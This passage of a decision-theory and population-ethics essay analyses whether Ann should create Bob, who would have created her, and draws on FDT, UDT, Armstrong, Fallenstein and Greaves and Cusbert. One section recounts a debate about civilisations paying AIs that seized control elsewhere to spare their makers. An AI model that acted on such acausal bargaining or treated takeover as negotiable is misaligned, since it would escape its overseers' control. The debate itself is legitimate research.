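Suppose instead that Ann describes Bob by his parents, his upbringing and his unpleasant manners. Each home world has a prior probability of 0.5, and 60% of the possible men who fit the description would create Ann in return, while the rest would create nobody. From the prior standpoint, creating Bob then brings Ann an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.6 × 70 = 21 and an expected loss of 15. If she restricts the name "Bob" to the 60%, he becomes perfectly reliable, but the prior probability of his home world falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Her expected gain is still 0.3 × 70 = 21, so redefining her partner doesn't improve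 the deal.

### Nicer partners and opposite ones

Once Ann can describe a partner with any character she likes, she has no obvious reason to choose Bob. Carol, for example, would offer the same terms but reduce the value of Ann's life by only 10. Let Ann's home world have a prior probability of 0.4, and Bob's and Carol's 0.3 each.

| Partner | Expected gain to Ann | Expected cost to Ann | Net gain |
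|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.3 × 70 = 21 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 9 |
| Carol | 0.3 × 90 = 27 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 23 |

If Ann's machine works only once, she should create Carol instead of Bob, even though Bob's offer was worth accepting. But if Carol's machine also works only once, Carol will prefer to create someone more agreeable than Ann, if she can think of anyone. Ann could define Carol as a person who would choose her anyway, but then Carol's promise, like Bob's, is true only by definition.

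If Ann can use the machine as often as she likes and her losses simply add up, she should create both of them. She would not have to fill her world with hypothetical people who would have made her, because their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Suppose that instead of Bob and Carol there are several men, all as disagreeable as Bob, who share the remaining probability of 0.6 equally. Ann would lose 12 in expectation by creating each one. With three men, each deal brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 70 = 14, so she should create all three. With four, each deal brings only 0.15 × 70 = 10.5, so she should create none. The number of candidates therefore matters, and it depends on how finely she distinguishes between possible men. If all four would be satisfied with any one of them existing, she could treat them as a single partner and create just one.

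A reader of the original puzzle described a more troublesome character, Anti-Bob, who creates Ann only if she would *not* create Bob. The rival of Prometheus caused the same problem for one-boxers. Suppose that Anti-Bob is as disagreeable as Bob, so Ann's life with him would also be worth 70, and that both predict her perfectly. Ann's home world still has a prior probability of 0.4.

| Bob's home world | Anti-Bob's home world | Creating Bob | Refusing |
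|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 63 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 49 | 61 |

When Bob and Anti-Bob are equally likely, their offers cancel out. Ann has the same chance of existing whichever policy she follows, so creating Bob only leaves her 12 worse off in expectation. She has a reason to create him only if his home world is more probable than Anti-Bob's by at least about 0.17.

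The length of their descriptions probably doesn't provide this difference, since Anti-Bob's rule is about as short as Bob's. Modal realism doesn't help either, because under it both men exist and there are infinitely many of each. A better argument appeals to their motives. Bob can gain from his policy, because the women he creates are the ones who would have created him. Anti-Bob puts up with Ann's company to reward her for refusing somebody else, and gets nothing for it. A person who chose a policy for his own benefit would be far more likely to choose Bob's. People who return favours are also far more common in ordinary life than people like Anti-Bob.

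How much this helps Ann depends on where her partners come from. If Bob lives in a distant region where people develop much as they do here, what she knows about people is good evidence about him. The same is true if he is merely possible but a coin toss could easily have led to his birth instead of hers, because he would have had an ordinary family and upbringing. But if Ann is considering every possible agent, her experience of people gives her very little evidence about how to weigh Bob against Anti-Bob.

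## Whether someone who already exists has reason to keep the deal

Suppose Ann has resolved all these doubts about her partner and knows that the two home worlds were equally likely, that Anti-Bob is too improbable to matter, and that Bob predicts her perfectly. She still knows that the coin landed in her favor, and that creating Bob will lower the value of her life from 100 to 70. Even people who take one box in Newcomb's problem disagree about whether she has any reason to create him.

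### Insurance sold too late

Stuart Armstrong, who thinks CDT gets Newcomb's problem wrong, argued in June 2017 that someone in Ann's position has no reason to keep the deal. His post in the *Acausal trade* series is about pre-existence deals, which supposedly bind agents because they would have accepted them before knowing whether they would exist. The most ambitious version covers every possible agent and requires whoever comes to exist to serve a single goal that combines what all of them would have wanted. Ann's bargain with Bob is the same type of deal with only two parties and one service.

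His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that expects to meet a predictor can profit by binding itself in advance, and this profit is what justifies the change.
2. Once the agent knows how a gamble turned out, it can no longer profit by binding itself to terms that would have been good beforehand.
3. No agent can bind itself before it exists.
4. By the first moment of its existence, an agent has already won the gamble over whether it would exist.
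5. So at no time when the agent could accept the deal does accepting it bring a profit.

The first step explains how Armstrong can favour one-boxing and still reject the deal. A CDT agent who expects to play Newcomb's game will change herself to take one box, because she expects to end up richer. This change covers only predictions Omega has not yet made, but an agent that understands the links FDT describes would see that it still loses out on earlier predictions and would fix that too. Each change is worth making at the time the agent makes it.

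In the counterfactual mugging, timing matters more. Armstrong thinks that any reasonable agent with time to prepare would make itself into one that pays. But if it first hears of the game when Omega announces tails, he thinks it has been lucky and sees no reason for it to undo its luck by paying. *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a similar distinction. It calls a case "all-upside" when an agent who reasons from an earlier standpoint does better by her own present judgment. The counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the gains go to other possible selves who the chooser no longer believes exist. Whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on whose prior one uses. Ann's deal is also mixed-upside.

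Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values, ones you consider stupid. Nobody can prepare for such a gamble before they are born. Armstrong thinks you shouldn't devote any effort to those other values now, because you would gain nothing by it.

A common complaint against CDT and EDT is also weaker here, because nobody can prepare for their own birth. LessWrong describes both theories as dynamically inconsistent in the counterfactual mugging, since their followers' preferences change once the coin has landed. If Ann refuses to create Bob, she isn't inconsistent in this way, because she never had an earlier preference for creating him.

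She also wouldn't come to regret refusing. Armstrong points out that even if an ideal follower of FDT had some abstract reason to accept the deal, one who had not accepted it would never find it profitable to change her mind. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when the agent can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. But persistence can't settle whether Ann has reason to keep the deal, because she has no motive to change whether she starts out as someone who creates on updateless grounds or as someone who refuses.

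Armstrong still listed pre-existence deals as an option when he summed up the series. Besides the lack of profit, he mentioned that the agents would need to share a prior and avoid making deals with logically impossible agents.

### Ignorance that a moment's thought would remove

Armstrong replaces Omega's coin with a multiplication to show that an agent shouldn't act on uncertainty she no longer has. Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323. For a moment the agent doesn't know the product and could commit to paying. Armstrong finds it obvious that she should work out the product instead. He says the same of any question she can answer with a little thought, such as one about a favourite book.

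From the prior standpoint, this isn't at all obvious. If the agent gives the product an even chance of being 323, committing herself is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Someone who checks and then refuses seems to give up that value.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, has given a better reason to check. Suppose Omega states an answer to a multiplication problem. If the answer is right, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is wrong, Omega pays her $10,000, provided that she would have handed over $100 if told it was right. Suppose the agent always does the multiplication, refuses if the stated answer is right, and pays if it is wrong. When Omega imagines telling her that 17 × 19 = 321, the imagined agent works out that this is false, realises that she is only part of a prediction, and pays. The real agent therefore collects $10,000. When the answer is right, she keeps her $100.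 If right and wrong answers are equally likely, her policy is worth $5,000 beforehand, which is $50 more than committing to pay. Soares adds that a more careful predictor could prevent this trick.

So Armstrong may be right about the multiplication, but the reason doesn't apply to Ann. If Bob imagines her standing in front of the machine, the Ann he imagines remembers the same parents and sees the same coin showing heads. Nothing she can check would distinguish her from the real Ann.

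### When the insurance is still in time

Armstrong allows three exceptions. The first concerns agents who were simulated before they existed. If simulated versions of both parties could have negotiated, they might have reached a deal that would have benefited them, though it never benefits the person who exists afterwards. But someone who cannot tell whether she is the simulation may be better off agreeing.

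Suppose Bob would predict Ann by running a simulation of her detailed enough to be conscious, and let s be the probability she assigns to being in that simulation. If she is in it, deciding to create Bob causes him to create a real Ann with a life worth 70. If she isn't, it leaves her 30 worse off. Assume that a simulated Ann cares about the real one as much as about herself. Creating Bob is then better when 70s > 30(1 − s), which means when s is above 0.3.

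The second exception is a network of agents who have all accepted the pre-existence deal and punish those who don't. If Ann's neighbours would make her life worse by more than 30 for refusing, she should create Bob, but only because refusing would leave her worse off. The third exception applies if the other worlds are real and Ann cares about what happens in them, in which case the bargain is ordinary acausal trade.

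There may be another exception. Armstrong's argument assumes that an agent knows from the start that it has won. That is true in his own example, since any agent wondering whether to serve the values it might have had must already have different ones. But Ann might not know whether she has won. Suppose she learns that she exists before she learns whether she is in her own home world or Bob's, and she has to decide at once whether she will create Bob if the world is hers. If the world is Bob's, she exists only because he predicted that she would create him.

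If we apply FDT's reasoning about transparent boxes, supposing that she refuses means supposing that she doesn't exist in that world. Creating is then worth 70 and refusing 50. An agent who accepts that reasoning has a reason to commit to the deal at her first moment, before she learns how the coin landed. Armstrong could answer that she already exists and gains nothing by securing her existence, but then it is unclear why she should still one-box after seeing that the box is full.

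### Choices made by people who are never run

Benja Fallenstein once held a view close to Armstrong's but had abandoned it by 2014. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented the updateless approach as a promising direction for research. Fallenstein's argument starts from the idea that a computer could in principle run a human mind. Some possible program would compute the thoughts of a person who was never born. If nobody runs that program, there is no conscious experience, but it would have printed "I think, therefore I am" if somebody had run it. Fallenstein calls such a person an l-zombie, short for "logical zombie".

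Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be large enough to contain every possible human brain. In a smaller world, however, the vast majority of possible people would be l-zombies. Fallenstein argues that even there, people can reasonably believe that they exist, and draw conclusions about the world from it, because everybody who actually has the thought "I exist" is right. The l-zombies who would have been wrong never think anything, so their mistakes do no harm.

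A predictor can make those mistakes harmful. In Fallenstein's example, Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. Omega offers a person a choice between (A) creating a benevolent AI that will secure humanity's future and (B) destroying humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what the person would choose if the coin landed heads. On tails, Omega would have created the AI if it had predicted B, and destroyed humanity if it had predicted A.

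| | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) | Prior chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose A | Humanity survives | Omega destroys humanity | 0.1% |
| Would choose B | Omega destroys humanity | Humanity survives | 99.9% |

The person has just heard Omega announce heads. If she updates on that experience, A looks clearly better. But if the coin had landed tails, nobody would have had the experience, and the version of her who hears "heads" would have been an l-zombie. Humanity's fate would still have depended on what that l-zombie would have chosen. The chooser, considered as a mathematical process, exists whichever way the coin lands, so Fallenstein argues that she has no evidence about the toss and should choose B. She has no reason to be cheerful, because anyone who actually experiences making this choice is in the world that Omega is about to destroy.

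Ann is in a similar position. In Bob's home world, no Ann ever stands in front of the machine, even if he creates her, because Bob already exists. His decision depends entirely on what an Ann who is never run would do.

Armstrong's argument about birth has the same form as one Fallenstein made in 2010. Fallenstein argued that the only reason to pay in a counterfactual mugging was that one would want to become someone who pays. To test this, Fallenstein considered a mugging that depends on a coin tossed a million years ago, which would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed the other way. Everybody has always been able to see that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so nobody has ever had a motive to become someone who pays in this case. Fallenstein concluded that one shouldn't pay.

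Fallenstein later objected that this reasoning assumes the person doing it is not an l-zombie, a program that nobody runs. If Alpha Centauri had turned purple, the person who has always seen it in its actual color would exist only as such a program, and a predictor could still have acted on what that program would do.

The objection is less decisive than it looks, because Fallenstein's argument shows only that a person cannot defend trusting her experience from the prior standpoint, not that she has to defend it from there. All the harm from that trust falls in the world where the coin landed the other way. If she trusts her experience, she believes that other world isn't actual, and so that no such harm occurs.

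### Whether an unused program has an output

Several readers objected that an l-zombie cannot affect anything, because a program that nobody runs has no output, only an output that it would have if somebody ran it. One compared it to a working pocket calculator that is never switched on, and so will never display the sum of 6 and 9. On this view, Fallenstein confuses two situations, one in which the program outputs the claim that it is conscious and another in which nobody runs it.

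Scott Garrabrant replied that a procedure's output is as definite as the digits of pi. His opponent answered that pi doesn't change when we calculate it, whereas a program may become conscious when somebody runs it. This is a good point about consciousness, but Bob doesn't need an unborn Ann to be conscious, only for there to be a fact about what she would do. The objectors grant that there is such a fact when they talk about what a program would output.

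Another reader suggested that if Omega works through a program in enough detail to know exactly what it will do, Omega has run the program. The reader compared denying this to insisting that your computer doesn't run JavaScript programs, but only works out what they would have displayed and then displays it. Defenders of Fallenstein replied that a prediction can be accurate without working through the program in that much detail. For example, someone who has watched a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess what it will do with 10,000.

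If the reader is right, Armstrong's exception for simulated agents covers Ann whenever Bob predicts her in enough detail. If Bob instead predicts her from general evidence about her, she has to rely on Fallenstein's argument or a similar one.

### The red button

Fallenstein's second reason for abandoning the earlier view was that attempts to make updating precise led to absurd advice in cases where a choice affects whether the chooser exists to make it.

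Suppose Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that will hurt you if you press it. Omega explains that it gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not. Otherwise it would have woken you without giving you a button. Pressing does nothing for humanity. Suppose also that humanity's survival is worth 1,000, the pain of pressing subtracts 1, the prior chance of survival is one half, and Omega's predictions are 99% accurate.

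| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survived, given that you have the button | 99% | 1% |
| Expected value after updating on having the button | 989 | 10 |
| Expected value from the prior standpoint | 499.5 | 500 |

Someone who updates and treats her choice as evidence will press, as if hurting herself could have saved the world. Fallenstein also tried assigning the value zero to every world in which this version of the chooser doesn't exist. Pressing still scores higher, by about 494.5 to 5. Worse, adding the same amount to the value of every world can change which option scores higher, though it should make no difference. Fallenstein concluded that updating was hopeless in general and that one should decide from the prior standpoint.

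But the example doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A follower of CDT who updates on having the button considers humanity's fate settled, sees that pressing will hurt, and doesn't press. The absurd advice comes from combining updating with treating one's choices as evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends even this combination. It argues that rules for updating on one's own existence are justified as rules for belief, so their working badly with EDT is not a good objection to them. Its author is also puzzled by how confident people are about these questions.

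The button is not directly relevant to the choice Ann makes when she knows where she is. She exists in her home world whatever she decides, so every method of updating leads her to refuse there.

### What the four theories advise

How much Ann knows when she decides matters more in some theories than in others. The table uses the same values as before, with a fair coin and a Bob who predicts perfectly without simulating her.

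| What Ann knows or takes as given | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is still in the air (impossible for Ann) | Create, if Bob's prediction is still to come | Create | Create | Create |
| She exists, but she doesn't know in whose home world | Refuse | Refuse | Create | Create |
| She is in her own home world | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the version | Create |
| She is in her own home world, and her prior already includes this | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

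When Ann doesn't know whose world she is in, CDT recommends refusing because if Bob was ever going to act, he already has. EDT recommends refusing because refusers who exist have better lives than creators, so learning that she will refuse is good news.

It is uncertain whether FDT advises Ann to create Bob, because the theory combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein discuss separately. The first is logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what an agent's decision procedure returns. These give Ann no reason to create Bob once she takes it as given that the coin landed heads. The second is policy selection, which does give her a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to select policies, so they would probably endorse creating Bob.

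UDT recommends creating Bob only if the prior it uses is early enough. One contributor has pointed out that a decision procedure can be updateless to different degrees, depending on which facts it takes for granted and which it treats as inputs. Ann's rule was to create Bob whenever (1 − p)v > c. If she becomes updateless today, using today's probabilities, then p is 1 and the left side is zero. She will therefore refuse to create Bob, though she will still keep every good bargain about future coin tosses.

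Wei Dai, who devised UDT, has not settled which prior to use for selfish values. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he says his position has changed little since he first wrote about the question. He was undecided then between freezing selfish values as they are now, rewinding them to an earlier state, and keeping a decision theory he calls "irrational".

Ann's values may matter as much as her decision theory. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that agents who are unsure which of several people they are will decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. He describes his theory as a version of UDT and FDT for such problems, so he doesn't reject updateless reasoning in general. Dai has suggested that a person might care somewhat less about worlds in which she doesn't exist,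 without ignoring them. If Omega asks for $100 on tails and offers only $101 on heads, a fully updateless agent pays, but one who gives the heads world 1% less weight does not.

Ann has a reason to create Bob only if she gives her life in his home world more than about 0.43 times the weight she gives her life in her own. The threshold was the same when both worlds were real. Another participant in these debates said he doesn't care about possible worlds other than the actual one, so he gives them zero weight, and he acknowledged that he might as well have updated. If Ann refuses to create Bob, an observer can't tell whether she follows CDT or follows UDT and cares only about the actual world.

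A neutral way to score the theories would help. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares EDT, CDT and a third theory it calls PDT by the average utility their followers obtain, and finds that no ranking is possible without further assumptions. If the agents' models of their situation are correct, and following a theory affects how well they do only through the act it implies, then PDT does best, followed by CDT and then EDT. The second condition would rule out a Bob who creates followers of UDT simply because he approves of the theory. Even when both conditions hold, the ranking in Ann's case depends on whether we choose to include agents who never exist in the average.

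### Insurance between civilisations

An online dispute about a much larger bargain raises the question of how much one may know before accepting. It concerned whether civilisations could insure each other against being wiped out by AI systems they fail to control. Civilisations that kept control of their AIs would search for those that lost it, and compensate the AIs that took over there for sparing their makers. Ryan Greenblatt defended the scheme, but Soares thought it would achieve little.

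In Soares's summary of the proposal, each surviving civilisation might set aside a millionth of its resources. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, and another factor of a thousand is lost to distance, transaction costs and outbidding others, each failed civilisation can expect a trillionth of its universe to be spent on it. Greenblatt considered this feasible. He thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the civilisations that look about as likely to fail as ours would actually fail. The remaining 0.1%, he thought, could easily rescue the rest.

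Soares objected that competent civilisations would find out that they were competent and would then not insure the others, just as nobody would share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that one might well share a pool with the smoker at age ten, before he started smoking. Greenblatt compared the scheme to a counterfactual mugging that depends on the twentieth digit of pi, where anyone could look up the digit but would rather make the deal before doing so.

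Soares doesn't think that an agent needs to have made a commitment in order to pay. In his view, a competent civilisation would imagine all the ways its history could have gone, without treating any one of them as the real one, and pay because it prefers the overall outcome in which everybody lives. This removes the first step of Armstrong's argument, that the reason to pay comes from the profit in binding oneself. Soares objects to the insurance scheme as a bad bargain. He treats such an offer as payment for ignoring some fact when deciding, and would accept if the payment were worth more than being able to use the fact. A civilisation's competence is closely tied to how well it reasons, so an offer that is good only for those who ignore their own competence resembles a contract that becomes void if one reads the small print. He also expects failures to be strongly correlated, which would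 leave few survivors to pay, and thinks that survivors would have better uses for their money.

Ann's deal passes this test more easily. She can reason just as well while ignoring which of them was born. Being able to use that fact is worth only 15 to her beforehand, while Bob's offer is worth 35. The risks are also ideal for insurance, because the coin guarantees that exactly one of them will exist to pay.

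A third participant thought that agents would often trade with parties who, as things turned out, would not exist without the trade. Including such parties gives an agent more offers to choose from, and those who badly want to exist may offer excellent terms. The agent will sometimes give something up and get nothing back, so the offers have to be good enough to make up for it, as Omega's $10,000 is in the counterfactual mugging. Agents seeking insurance might be more reluctant, because they want to be sure of a tolerable outcome and a partner who turns out not to exist cannot provide one.

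That participant was describing agents who still judge offers by the probabilities they held before learning who existed. For them, the terms of the deal already account for the risk that Bob doesn't exist. Armstrong's agent learns who exists before she can agree to anything, and by then nothing Bob could have offered would be enough.

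## Whether being created is a benefit that can be traded

Armstrong and his critics disagree about whether Bob's offer comes too late, but they don't question whether he has anything to offer. Ann assumes that he does when she calculates that he would raise her from 0 to 70 in his home world. But if he refuses, she doesn't exist in that world, so she can't be at 0 there.

### What the zero stands for

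The scores could mean that existing is better for Ann than never existing, only that Ann prefers worlds that contain her, or that a world is better for having Ann in it. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. For example, a person might want to exist in every possible world, even though he would be miserable in most of them and make life worse for others in all of them.

The deal requires only that each agent want the other to create them, whether or not being created benefits them. Expected utility ranks policies by what the agent wants, and people can want things that do them no good. A novelist may pay a friend to publish her last book after she dies, and the friend gives her what she paid for by publishing it, even if the dead can't benefit. In the same way, Bob has something to offer Ann if she wants his home world to contain her.

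When we score never existing at 0, we aren't assigning a level of welfare to an Ann who never existed. We could add 1,000 to every score, so that never existing gets 1,000, life alone 1,100 and life with Bob 1,070, and creating him would still score 20 points higher, because only the differences between scores matter. By scoring life with Bob at 70, we suppose that Ann would choose it over any gamble that gave her less than a 70% chance of living alone and otherwise no existence.

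Ann can have such a preference without settling whether never existing would have been bad for her. But if it couldn't have been bad for her, her preference looks less like self-interest and more like wanting a particular song to have been written. That makes it harder to see why she should give up nearly a third of the value of her own life to satisfy it.

### Whether existing can be better for someone

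John Broome argued in 1999 that living can never be better for a person than never having lived. If it were, never having lived would have been worse for her, but in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Jan Narveson raised a similar difficulty in 1967 by asking whether a happy child is happier than he was before he was born. Parfit held that causing someone to exist can be good for them without being better for them than never existing.

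In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) reply that Broome's conclusion doesn't follow. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states of affairs and a person, which holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract and can exist without coming about. So Ann, who exists, can truly say that existing is better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, it would not have been true that this was worse for her, because the relation requires her to exist. Her claim therefore implies nothing absurd about the case in which she never exists.

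Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, compare existing with never existing by using the fitting-attitudes analysis, which explains value in terms of the attitudes it is fitting to have. On this analysis, existing is better for Ann than never existing if someone who cares about her ought to prefer, for her sake, that she exist.

This helps Ann assess what Bob would do for her, because she makes that assessment in a world where she exists. It is less helpful for assessing what she would do for him. Bob does not exist until she switches on the machine, so being created becomes better for him only if she does.

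In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, an essay in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert find two premises in Broome's argument. The first is that if one outcome is better for a person than another, it would be better for her whichever of the two came about. The second is that an outcome can be better for a person only if she exists. Together they imply that only outcomes in which she exists can be better or worse for her.

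Greaves and Cusbert argue that this argument proves too much. Suppose Connie doesn't exist but could have had a life worth either 20 or 10. Almost everyone would say the life worth 20 is better for her. But the second premise implies that it isn't, because Connie doesn't exist. Anyone who thinks such comparisons must hold in both of the compared worlds has no good reason to let them vary across other worlds. So if the comparison fails in the actual world, it must fail in every world, including those where Connie exists. The same reasoning applies to everyone who might not have existed, so no outcome could be better than any other for any of us. People who agree with Broome's conclusion therefore need a different argument for it.

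Greaves and Cusbert reject the second premise. A father can truly tell his daughter that beans are good for her even if she never eats any, because he means that her health would improve if she did. Likewise, they suggest, "this outcome is better for Connie" compares two ways things could go for her, which they call lives. The comparison holds between the lives, so it doesn't require Connie to exist. One way things could go for a person is that she is never born, which they call a null life. Nobody can live a null life, but a person can have one, just as a house can be free of Tom even if Tom never existed.

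Once null lives are on the list, we can ask how they rank against other lives. Greaves and Cusbert regard this as a question about value that metaphysics can't settle, and they lean towards different answers. They add that if it matters to a person what the world without her is like, there may be several null lives, and no single score would fit them all. Ann can ignore this because her sums include only one world without her, the one where Bob lives alone.

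Another argument is that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because an outcome is better for her only if it gives her more well-being, and she has no level of well-being in a world where she doesn't exist, just as a man without a bank account has no balance rather than a balance of zero. Melinda Roberts, among others, holds that a person who doesn't exist does have zero well-being, because nothing raises or lowers it. Greaves and Cusbert think the argument is circular, since having no well-being might be like not being rich, which is true of people who never existed. The bank account analogy doesn't refute them, because even if having no balance differs from having a balance of zero, a man can still prefer having £100 in an account to having no account.

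Even if existing can be compared with never existing, it could be worse. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing is better than any life that contains some pain. If he were right, and Ann's preferences followed what was good for her, v would be negative and Bob could offer her only a harm. The model assumes that v is positive, so it doesn't show that he is wrong.

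### Whether Ann owes Bob his existence

Parfit also described the non-identity problem, which arises when the choices that affect people also determine who will exist. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, illustrates it with people in the twenty-second century who will be short of resources because we wasted them. If we had turned down the heating and taken fewer showers, different couplings would have produced different people. We couldn't have saved anything for the people who will actually go short, because saving it would have kept them from existing.

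Bob would be in the same position. If Ann creates him and he finds that nobody likes him, he can't object that she should have given him a better life, assuming her only alternative was not to create him. If she refuses to create him, there is nobody to object. Either way, she doesn't make him worse off in the way that breaking a promise to someone does.

This doesn't mean that Ann may create anyone she likes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a choice between a future of people with excellent lives and a future of entirely different people with hellish ones. If existence is never better or worse for anyone, and one future can be better than another only by being better for someone, then neither future is better. They consider this conclusion clearly wrong.

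Velleman argues that even if exactly the same people would exist whatever we did, our policies could not harm them in the way that matters. In his view, first-personal concern depends on certain causal links. A woman can think of a child in an old photograph as "me", for example, because her memories come from that child's experiences. Parfit imagined a machine that makes an exact replica of him on Mars while the original lives on for a few days. Velleman says the two men lack this kind of link because neither can inherit traces of the other's experiences.

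No trace can pass between the Ann who was born to her parents and the Ann whom Bob would make, so on Velleman's view neither has a first-personal stake in the other. A person choosing between two jobs is linked to both of her possible futures, but Ann was never at a point from which both of her lives could follow. She could still want the other Ann to exist, as she might want a sister to exist. The model then has to discount the other Ann's life, as it did when both home worlds were real. If the discount is steep enough, Ann has no reason to create Bob.

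Ann may also wonder whether she has a moral reason to give Bob a good life. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a person just because her life would be worth living. He explains this by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares them to our reasons to keep the promises we make, which give us no reason to make promises in order to keep them.

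If Frick is right, Ann never owes it to Bob to create him. Before she switches on the machine, there is no Bob to owe it to, and afterwards she has already created him. Any reason she has to create him must come from how her policy benefits her.

*On the value of coming into existence* (Holtug 2001) argues that failing to come into existence can harm a person, in an important sense. But if Ann harms Bob by refusing to create him, she also harms every other possible person to whom the machine could have given a good life. So only Bob's willingness to create her explains why she should favour him over the others.

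*It's Good To Create Happy People* challenges the asymmetry with a choice between three buttons:

- The first creates a new person with a life worth 100.
- The second raises the welfare of Joe, who already exists, by half a unit.
- The third creates the same new person with a life worth only 10 and raises Joe's welfare by one unit.

If creating a happy person is neutral, helping Joe by half a unit is better than creating someone whose life is worth 100. Creating her with a life worth 10 and helping Joe by one unit is better still, since Joe gets more. But creating her with a life worth 100 is surely better than creating her with a life worth 10 and helping Joe by one unit. This ranking is circular, so the post concludes that creating a happy person can't be neutral.

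Frick can avoid this problem because he rejects one version of the principle that the ranking of two options can't depend on which other options are available. But if the post is right that the world is better for containing a happy Bob, Ann has a reason to create him that doesn't depend on whether he would have created her. She would have just as much reason to create an equally happy man who would have refused to create her.

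### The deal under four preferences

The deal depends on what its parties want, so the table shows what happens to it when Ann wants something else. We still assume that the coin is fair and that Bob predicts perfectly, and we evaluate each policy from the prior standpoint. In the last two rows, Bob's values mirror Ann's, and the totals include both parties' welfare.

| What Ann wants | Creating Bob | Refusing | Difference |
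|---|---|---|---|
| The preference assumed so far | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Only that her life as it is should go well | 35 | 50 | −15 |
| Not to cease existing, though she doesn't mind never having existed | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| To exist in as many worlds as possible | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| The greatest total welfare, if Bob would create her whatever she did | 140 | 120 | +20 |
| The greatest total welfare, if Bob would refuse whatever she did | 120 | 100 | +20 |

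If Ann cares only about her life as it is, she gives no weight to anything in Bob's home world, so she counts only the expected loss of 15. She would refuse any deal that required a sacrifice, however small, even if Bob were perfectly reliable.

Suppose Ann would mind ceasing to exist but wouldn't mind never having existed. She then cares how good her life in Bob's home world would be if she had one, but not whether she has one. For this comparison, we can therefore score never existing at 70, the same as the life Bob would give her, which makes refusing worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85. We couldn't use that score in every comparison, because she would also be indifferent between never existing and a life worth 90, yet she prefers 90 to 70. The three-button argument relies on the same feature of the view that creation is neutral.

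Both of these preferences make the deal worth −15, but they lead to different choices if Bob offers something other than existence. Suppose he would create Ann in any case, but would help her to a life worth 70 instead of 30 if she would have created him. If Ann cares only about her life as it is, she still loses 15. If she doesn't mind never having existed, she expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 from his help, for a net gain of 5, so she accepts.

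If Ann wants to exist in as many worlds as possible, she scores 100 for each world that contains her, however her life goes there. Her sacrifice doesn't affect her score, so she accepts the deal even if Bob's company would make her miserable in both worlds. She needs him to predict only slightly better than chance. She would also create all four of the disagreeable men whom the earlier Ann turned down, and as many more as her machine allowed. In a milder version, Ann cares how well her life goes but adds 50 for each world in which she exists. Creating Bob is then worth 120 and refusing is worth 75.

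Bob might also have this preference, even if his life would be full of pain. The two could then agree to a deal that each sincerely wants, and their preferences would make it rational for them. But those preferences aren't enough to make the deal a kindness, and the asymmetry gives each a strong moral reason not to create the other.

If Ann wants the greatest total welfare, creating Bob raises the total in her home world from 100 to 140. With a fair coin, the expected gain from the prior standpoint is 20, whether Bob would certainly create her or certainly refuse. She would create him even if his home world were so improbable that no self-interested person would trade with him. If each took away 60 from the other's life, the total would be only 80, and she would not create him. His promise makes no difference in either case, at least if he also wants the greatest total welfare. He will then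 create her exactly when that raises the total, so she doesn't need to offer him anything.

### The neighbours

The sums so far include only Ann and Bob, but a man who is disagreeable to Ann will probably be disagreeable to other people too. Suppose that she has ten neighbours, and that Bob's arrival would make each of their lives worse by 5. A self-interested Ann still compares 70 with 50 and creates him. But in her home world the neighbours together lose 50, Ann loses 30 and Bob gains 70, so the total falls by 10.

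If Ann cares about her neighbours, she can include their losses in her calculation, giving them a weight w relative to her own. Her expected gain from the deal is then 20 − 0.5 × 50 × w, and she should refuse if w is more than 0.8. If Bob would upset a whole town and the losses came to 500, she should refuse if w is more than 0.08.

Because of the neighbours, Bob's promise can also affect Ann's decision when she wants the greatest total welfare. Suppose that Ann, unlike Bob, would bother nobody but her partner, and that creating her would raise the total in Bob's home world by 40. If Bob also wants the greatest total, he will create her whatever she does, so Ann should not create him, for her neighbours' sake. But if he creates only people who would have created him, her refusal would lose the 40. From the prior standpoint, creating him is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 more than refusing,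 so Ann creates him even though this makes the actual world worse.

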